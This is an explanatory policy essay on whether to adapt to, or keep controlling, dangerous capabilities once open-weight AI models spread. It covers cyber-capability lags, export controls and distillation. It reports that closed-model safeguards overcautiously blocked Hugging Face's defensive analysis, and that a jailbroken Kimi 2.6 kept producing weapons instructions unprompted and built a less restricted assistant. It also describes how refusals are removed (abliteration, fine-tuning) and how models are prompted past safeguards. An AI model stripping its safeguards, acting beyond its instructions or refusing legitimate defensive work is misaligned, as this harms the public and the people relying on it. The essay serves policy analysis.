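# Accepting a less safe world or insisting on control once dangerous AI capabilities are openly available

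## What is the choice, and when does it arise?

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers train a model by adjusting these numbers using a very large set of examples. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

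The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so that other people can download, run and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and the public can use the model only through the developer's service, such as a chat application or a programming interface. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven degrees of access, from models that no outsider can use to releases of weights, training data and code with no restriction on use. Services that let customers retrain a model on their own examples still count as closed, because the developer still hosts the result.

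People often call open-weight models "open source", but the label is usually inaccurate because most developers don't release the training data or training code. Some also attach licences that forbid certain uses. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such restrictions have much effect, because Chinese military users allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

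Publishing a model is usually beneficial. Universities and small firms that could never pay for training can study the model, adapt it to a minority language or a narrow task, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. The problem arises with dangerous capabilities, which could substantially help someone cause mass harm, for example by attacking critical networks or making a pathogen. When anyone can download a model with these capabilities, neither its developer nor a government can supervise everyone who uses it. One response is to accept a less safe world and prepare for it. Another is to keep pressing for controls, including ones that authorities can enforce only partly or not at all.

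### What a developer gives up by publishing

Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can watch for abuse. CBS News reported in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) that Anthropic had found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of a closed model can also fix a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. A partial withdrawal took place in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

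None of these measures affects copies on other people's computers. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. A developer can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

The safeguards inside the model are also easier to remove. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a user who has the weights can train that tendency away or cut out the part of the model that produces refusals, which is known as abliteration. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. That is a sweeping claim, and he has a commercial interest in making it, but a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face did return more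 than 8,000 models. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary retraining for harmless purposes had this effect, sometimes without it showing up in standard tests.

The same freedom from the developer's control can help people who defend systems. In July 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI broke into its servers, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

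Publication is the most obvious route to proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors nobody can supervise. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model could also remove its safeguards in the same way, though as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft. A rival can also copy much of a model's ability at lower cost through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's outputs.

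### The moment of decision

The choice comes up separately for each capability. At first only a few closed models have the capability, and prevention is most feasible because a handful of companies can supervise all use. Open-weight models catch up after a lag, and in early 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the overall gap at less than a year on prominent tests. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the lag an adaptation buffer, because defenders know what is coming and still have time to prepare. Once a developer publishes the weights of a model with the capability, nobody can undo the release, and the main question left is how much harm will follow.

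Toner, who works on AI policy, thought in April 2025 that one such period had already begun. OpenAI had just said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. By her reasoning, that was the time to start work on countermeasures, before any open-weight model could offer the same help.

In practice, it is hard to tell when the choice arises. Assessors often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that each release in a series can pass this test even though together they increase risk by a large amount. A society could then reach a much higher level of risk without having decided to accept it at any single release.

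The question became a public dispute in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3 came near the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, though Moonshot said it still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it suspected of improper distillation, and some officials reportedly considered forbidding American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to prohibit open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reported 235 signatories, including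 Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI, which was added later. By 3 August there were more than 270. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his own position on 27 July.

The signatories conceded that the original developer can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Amodei similarly wrote on Anthropic's website that nobody can withdraw weights after release. They disagree about what should follow from this.

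### Two responses at full strength

Prevention covers measures meant to stop or delay proliferation, such as controls on the sale of advanced chips, compulsory tests before release, protection of weights against theft, and bans. Adaptation covers measures that reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread or soon will. Adaptation can also involve controls on what people do. For example, a rule that makes laboratories screen orders for synthetic DNA counts as adaptation because it works however many copies of a model are in circulation.

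Someone who puts adaptation first starts from what other people will probably do. Developers in several countries publish weights, and a capability cannot be recalled once any one of them has released it, so a policy that depends on all of them holding back will very likely fail at some point. On this view, it is sensible to plan for a higher level of continuing risk, much as a city on a fault line plans for earthquakes. That means screening DNA orders, dividing computer networks so that an intruder cannot cross them, keeping backups offline and stockpiling vaccines. These measures help whether an attacker uses an open-weight model, a stolen one or no AI at all. However, Bengio and colleagues found little research on how well most such measures would work against harm that AI makes easier.

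Someone who insists on prevention can accept that some developers will evade the rules and still think the rules are worth having. Most companies have offices, staff and investors, and they obey laws that others break. Each developer that holds back removes one source of the capability, or at least delays it. Some of the harms may also be too large for any society to absorb, in which case planning to live with them would fail. The best argument for prevention is that a government can later lift a mistaken restriction but cannot undo a mistaken release.

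### Distinctions on which the dispute turns

Both sides easily confuse a forecast of how safe the world will be with a standard for how safe it ought to be. A road authority may expect a certain number of deaths next year, and staff hospitals to match, without thinking the number acceptable or repealing the speed limit. The less safe baseline is a forecast of this kind. To "accept" it can mean expecting it or finding it tolerable, and much of the anger in the debate comes from people hearing the second meaning when a speaker intended the first. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan forecast that dangerous capabilities will "inevitably" become widely available. Concluding from this that governments should stop trying to restrict them requires a further premise,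 for instance that trying does more harm than good. The opposite mistake, believing that a capability will stay out of reach because it ought to, is just as common.

People also confuse stopping a capability for good with delaying it. Suppose a rule keeps some ability out of open-weight models for an extra ten months. The rule has failed as a ban, but its value as a delay depends on what hospitals and power companies did with the extra time. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, as they usually call prevention, appear in public to be asking for a permanent barrier, but when she presses them, they turn out to want open releases to come a year or two later. She rejects the permanent barrier and supports the delay.

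Misuse, in which people use AI as a tool to do harm, should also be distinguished from loss of control, in which AI systems do harm by acting against the wishes of everyone responsible for them. Societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than humans, which is why Toner limits her argument to misuse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also treat terrorism and loss of control as separate threats. A measure may work well against one and not at all against the other. Stockpiled vaccines help after a biological attack, whoever planned it, but they do not help anyone regain control of an AI system that has escaped supervision.

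Real cases can be close to the border between misuse and loss of control. Researchers at Mindgard interfered with the system instructions of Kimi 2.6, another of Moonshot's open-weight models, and led it to treat their exchange as a test in a sealed environment. By Mindgard's account, which CBS News reported, the model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, went on generating material without further prompting, and set up an assistant with even fewer restrictions. This counts as misuse because a person started it, and nothing in the account suggests that the researchers could not have stopped it. But they had not spelled out the later steps, and Moonshot could not have noticed those steps if the model had been running on a downloaded copy.

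### Who stands where

Few people in this debate hold either position in its pure form. Toner favours adaptation but, as already described, supports short delays. Narayanan and Kapoor go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They centre policy on resilience, their word for most of what adaptation covers, and tell governments to reject nonproliferation. But they also want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect, and their later essay accepts that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The signatories of the July letter belong on this side because they oppose prohibition, though they would not say they accept a less safe world, since they believe openness may make AI safer.

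Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, are closer to prevention. They want states to keep catastrophic capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors by controlling chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into AI services. They do not expect this to work perfectly, and they write that their proposed location checks and locks for chips would only reduce the number of working smuggled chips. Özcan and colleagues take a middle position and would let a developer publish a model once there is credible evidence that its risks are manageable.

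Amodei is also closer to prevention, but he rejects a ban on open-weight models and writes that Anthropic has never advocated one. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He supports keeping powerful chips out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests come closest to the restrictions that the signatories fear, because a mandatory test has little force unless developers must withhold the weights of models that fail it.

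## How quickly do dangerous capabilities become openly available?

A dangerous capability can become openly available in two ways. A well-funded developer can publish the weights of a model that has it, giving everyone access on the day of release. Or training such a model can become cheap enough for small groups to do it themselves. A few companies decide whether to publish weights, and recently publication has come months after the first closed model with the capability. Training costs depend on progress across the whole industry and will probably take years to fall far enough. Even if every developer stopped publishing weights, the capability would still spread eventually, as long as training costs kept falling.

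### Why a fixed capability gets harder to guard

Training the best model costs more each year, while matching a model from a few years ago costs less. Toner therefore distinguishes policies with frontier targets from those with fixed-capability targets. A frontier target is whatever the most capable models can do at the time. For example, a scheme to track who is closest to building AI that matches people at most work has a frontier target. Only a few organisations can compete at that level, and their computing clusters may hold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so a government can find them. A fixed-capability target is one level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid. Reaching that level gets cheaper, so the authorities have more people to watch every year.

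Preventing terrorist misuse means keeping a fixed level of capability away from attackers, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, even if better ones exist. Toner thinks AI has developed the way nuclear technology would have if the amount of uranium needed for a small weapon had kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first have watched a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would have become more intrusive and less effective.

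Cheaper training also helps the largest developers, who can use the same chips to train better models. New dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in their models, and for a while few others can afford to reproduce them.

### How long until a small budget is enough

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long that period lasts. Suppose the first model with some capability costs C to train, and the cost of training an equally capable one falls by a factor of f each year. After t years the cost is C divided by f multiplied by itself t times. An actor with a budget of B can afford the model when that cost has fallen to B, which happens after

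t = ln(C/B) / ln(f)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the first model costs $100 million and an ordinary actor can spend $100,000, the cost has to fall a thousandfold.

| Yearly fall in cost (f) | Years until $100,000 is enough |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 1.7 |

The value of f is very uncertain. A threefold yearly fall matches a rough estimate of how fast better training methods have reduced the computing power needed for a given result since 2014. The larger values in the table are assumptions that allow for faster progress. Progress could also slow, because chips will run into physical limits and researchers may use up the easy improvements. Toner observes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. If that were a thousandfold fall in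 two years, f would be about 32. But her observation is informal, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so the observation doesn't establish the value of f.

A larger budget shortens the wait surprisingly little. An actor with ten times as much money gets the capability 2.1 years sooner if f is 3, and about seven months sooner if f is 60. The formula accounts only for money, but a small group would also need skilled people and suitable training data, which would lengthen the wait.

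The formula applies only to people who train a model from scratch. Once a developer has published the weights of a capable model, others pay only to run it or train it a little further, so B can be very small.

### The British measurement of the lag

Publication has recently been faster than anything in the table. The most detailed public measurement comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers hacking ability. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

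One part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen were suitable for a technically trained person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

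AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

AISI concluded from these results that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking even when new. V4-Pro's lag on that test was therefore longer than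 seven months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on tasks that both solved every time. AISI used other companies to host the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

The study's simulated network had no defensive software and no defenders responding to the attack, and the test didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. Well-defended real networks are harder to attack. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. It warned against drawing conclusions about other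 capabilities, so the study provides no evidence about how far open-weight models lag in biology.

### American assessments and newer models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested GLM-5.2 in the same month and reached a similar figure for hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

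p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

To compare models on one scale, CAISI chose the scores that best fitted the results of many models on many tests. On this scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Across all subjects, its ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

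Some results suggest that public tests understate the lag. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. When CAISI ran a widely used public test of software engineering, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be well below even Opus 4.6. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, deliberately or not, without improving it equally at other work. Clark (2026) suspected this of Kimi K3 in *Import AI 465*, though he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

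Kimi K3 nevertheless moved open-weight models forward. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together in July, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. Measured by first complete success, Kimi K3 was about three months behind Mythos Preview, but the best closed models succeeded in six or seven runs out of ten.

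The institutes also used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser into exploits, or working methods of attack. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models built exploits of this kind for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 built none.

Only weeks later, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, did much better at this kind of task. Z.ai announced it in August and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that open-weight models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China,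 open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones.

Other testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking but disagreed about how far behind it was. NIST estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from several hacking tests. Z.ai's own results on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, put it ahead of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in the comparison, which would mean no lag. The gap looked wider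 on long attacks. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate, slightly different assessment.

In later commercial tests, results also depended on the task. The evaluation company Vals built two simulated company networks and compared an unspecified DeepSeek model with a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol that only approved customers can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that DeepSeek met 73% of objectives overall and the OpenAI model met 81%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's, DeepSeek met 21 of 31 objectives and GPT-6 Sol met 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

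In November the Israeli company A Security planted flaws in small web applications and asked seven models to exploit them. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash exploited 93% of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The flaws were relatively routine, and the test did not include GPT-6 Astra or any Anthropic model. But much criminal hacking relies on routine flaws, and attackers may be able to exploit those without waiting for open-weight models to catch up with the frontier.

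Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Most users would have to rent machines to run it, though the prices above suggest this is affordable. Smaller models can also be useful to an attacker. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two flaws, including a recent one in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

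### How distillation shortens the lag

The developer of a new frontier model spends much of its budget finding out what works, which includes trying training methods that fail and paying people to write or check examples. A rival that uses distillation avoids part of this cost by training its own model on the finished model's answers and intermediate steps, recorded over many tasks. The rival's model learns from them how to break up a problem or recover from a mistake, so it doesn't have to discover this by trial and error. In the formula, distillation lowers the cost of the copy as soon as the original is available, without years of general progress.

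It is hard to say how much of the recent catching up came from distillation. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They had not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Outsiders can rarely settle such a claim, because models trained on similar data can give similar answers without distillation.

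A distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* reports that GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 in a test of ten scenarios. The scenarios were based on flaws the researchers had found themselves, including one that let them take over accounts at a major American bank. A developer can keep training a model after distillation, and the extra training may improve on what the model copied.

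Distillation may also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for K3's weakness at building exploits. Such a gap could plausibly arise because closed services block many requests for exploits, leaving a rival few examples to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models would slow the spread of the most dangerous skills even while general ability spread quickly.

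### Why the next lag may be different

The lag between closed and open-weight models can be measured only after an open-weight model has caught up. When AISI tested GLM-5.2 in July, it matched the model's capabilities to those of closed models from November and February. AISI warned that this result did not predict how long open-weight models would take to match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that had made some of the largest advances it had ever seen. Any average of past lags leaves out the capabilities that open-weight models haven't reached yet. These may be the hardest to copy, so the average may well be too short.

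Closed models have since become more capable. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much better protected simulated network, with no attack route deliberately built in. Both models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists three caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on this network, so nobody knows how far behind open-weight models are.

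Open-weight models can also improve suddenly. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2 and uses the same base model, which is the model produced by the first and largest stage of training. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which a model practises particular tasks. For GLM-5.3, these tasks included finding security flaws in controlled environments. If post-training alone can produce such gains, other people may be able to add a dangerous capability to weights that are already public. Toner similarly warned in 2025 that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

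Finally, the lag depends on whether developers choose to publish their models' weights. Moonshot scheduled the release of Kimi K3's weights for less than two weeks after it began offering the model through its own service, and Z.ai added a two-week delay for GLM-5.3. If the few companies that make the best open-weight models decided to keep the next ones closed, the lag could grow by a year or more without any change in what they can build.

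## Which controls can still be enforced?

Governments and companies can intervene at several points before a model's weights become public, and at a few points afterwards. How well a control works depends on who must comply, how anyone would notice a breach, and how hard it is to evade. Hardly any control stops everyone, but one that delays a capability by some months, or keeps it from people with little money or skill, is still partly enforceable. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can help even though developers lose control of a model once it is published, provided governments apply them at the right chokepoints, which are scarce inputs or services that a government can supervise.

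### Chips

The supply of advanced chips is the earliest point at which a model can be controlled. A large training run needs thousands of them, and they are expensive physical goods that few companies can make. The United States already restricts their sale to China, but a Chinese company could still rent time on American chips in another country's data centre. BIS, the export-control agency of the US Department of Commerce, says a rule it released in November is meant to close this gap (BIS, 2026).

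The rule applies to anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the supplier needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that share work count as one, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting a training run between them.

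Detection depends largely on records. BIS expects suppliers to document how a data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre won't provide this information, the authorities presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers intermediaries that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. Even chips already installed can require a new authorisation if the data centre starts renting them to such a company.

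A rough calculation shows what the threshold would hinder. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. Suppose each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of its rated speed for this kind of work. Then 750 chips would need

2 × 10^25 / (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds,

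or just over two years. A developer that stayed under the threshold could hardly train a leading model from scratch. It could do much more with post-training, which usually takes far less computing power and which, by Z.ai's account, produced all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2.

Companies can evade chip controls by hiding who the real customer is. US officials think this is likely enough in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil that most shipments of advanced chips to those countries will now need a licence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. A developer can also switch to Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, Z.ai purportedly trained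 GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips.

Chip controls may also encourage developers to publish their models' weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve customers while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve the models instead. So a control that slows training might still increase the share of finished models that become public.

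### Distillation and training data

A developer can try to stop rivals from distilling its closed model, because every request passes through its own service. With Fable 5, released in June, Anthropic routes some suspected distillation requests to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Hawley in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet*. The weaker model's answers are less useful to a rival for distillation.

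Developers struggle to recognise rivals who are copying their models. Someone who wants thousands of worked solutions to programming problems may be training a competing model or running a large software business. A rival can also spread its requests over many accounts or buy access through another firm. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, and finding out which laboratory receives the answers is harder still. Governments can threaten sanctions against companies that distil others' models, but outsiders seldom have proof, as the disagreement over GLM-5.2 showed. When the model being copied is open-weight, its developer never sees the requests.

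Developers who intend to publish a model can also make it less dangerous before release. Training it to refuse requests is a weak safeguard, because users can remove the refusals and the underlying knowledge remains. Filtering material on, say, attack methods out of the training data keeps the model from learning it. Anyone who wants the model to have that ability then has to teach it, which takes suitable data, skill and computing power.

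Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told the Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson that removing material on hacking balanced cost and effectiveness well, but that no existing method could completely eliminate a model's risk. One reason is that users can supply the missing information in their questions. Another is that useful and dangerous knowledge overlap. A model has to understand a flaw in a program to repair it, so a developer can't remove everything relevant to hacking without making the model a worse programmer. Filtering probably works better where the dangerous material is more specialised.

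Outsiders cannot easily verify that a company has filtered its training data. Most open-weight developers keep this data private, so a regulator would have to inspect the company's records or test the finished model.

### Tests and staged release

Testing before release is a developer's last chance to find a dangerous capability while it can still be withheld. Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. For an open-weight model, a serious assessment has to consider what other people could do with the weights, so testers would need to remove the model's refusals and try training it further, as an attacker would. Even then, they might miss an improvement that somebody discovers a year later.

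In mid-2026, the United States did not require developers to submit to such tests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that an executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which developers can offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the administration's new guidelines exempted open-weight models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If the report is right, the framework left out models whose release cannot be reversed.

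Government testers have sometimes gained access to foreign models anyway. British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. The tests gave defenders early warning, but neither institute could have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private.

Staged release means giving a model to selected users first and to everyone later. Only the developer has to comply, and a breach is obvious once the weights appear online. The early users can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. But the delay ends if one of them leaks the weights or if another developer publishes an equally capable model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* remarks that unauthorised users regularly get hold of even closed models, citing Mythos Preview as an example.

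### Hosts and business users

After a model is published, a government could still order websites to stop offering it for download or order data centres to stop running it. Whether websites have complied is easy to check, but removing the downloads does little about copies stored elsewhere. Orders to data centres matter more for large models, because most people can run those only on rented machines. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

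A host knows when it is offering GLM-5.2 as a service, but it knows much less when a customer rents bare machines and loads its own files. Identity checks on customers would help investigators after an attack, but a host could detect the model only by inspecting what its customers run, and many of them chose an open-weight model to keep their data private. The November chip rule already makes data centres check who their customers are, but it targets large amounts of computing power and companies from particular countries. A criminal group running one copy of a model would be far below its threshold. Controls on hosts would also miss small models, which run on privately owned machines.

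Some American officials considered banning companies from using Chinese open-weight models, which would affect a large market. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for almost 60% of the text processed through OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Their share had nearly tripled since January.

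Companies with offices, auditors and government contracts would mostly obey such a ban. But they might break it without knowing, because developers often build new models on older ones. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that outsiders inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0 and discovered that it was built on DeepSeek V3. The model was Japan's largest at its launch in March, and a government programme partly funded it. A less careful or more secretive developer might not have left that evidence in the files.

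A ban on business use would also do little about misuse, because a hacker who already breaks the law would download the model anyway. It could reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, a dependence that worries many of the officials Rogin and Frankel describe. The ban would affect the dangers discussed here mainly through developers, since a laboratory that loses American customers has less money and perhaps less reason to publish.

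### The June order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict access to a closed model. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and released Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, could use either version.

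Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the government's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time. The company disabled both models that night, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the order still allowed to use the models. The government could easily enforce the order against the company, but nobody could enforce its distinction between foreigners and Americans.

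The administration and Anthropic disagreed about whether the order was justified. The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), writing that every model it tested, including several of its own older models and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but others can check the claim about Kimi K2.7 because its weights are public.

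If Anthropic is right, foreign attackers could already find the reported flaws with an open-weight model, so the order did not keep that ability from them. R Street's *Model Panic*, an essay by a think tank that favours limited government, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only controls who can use it easily. In June the answer depended on the capability. Several models could already find the flaws in the Amazon report. Mythos 5's full hacking ability was not openly available, so restricting it could make a real difference as long as no open-weight model matched it.

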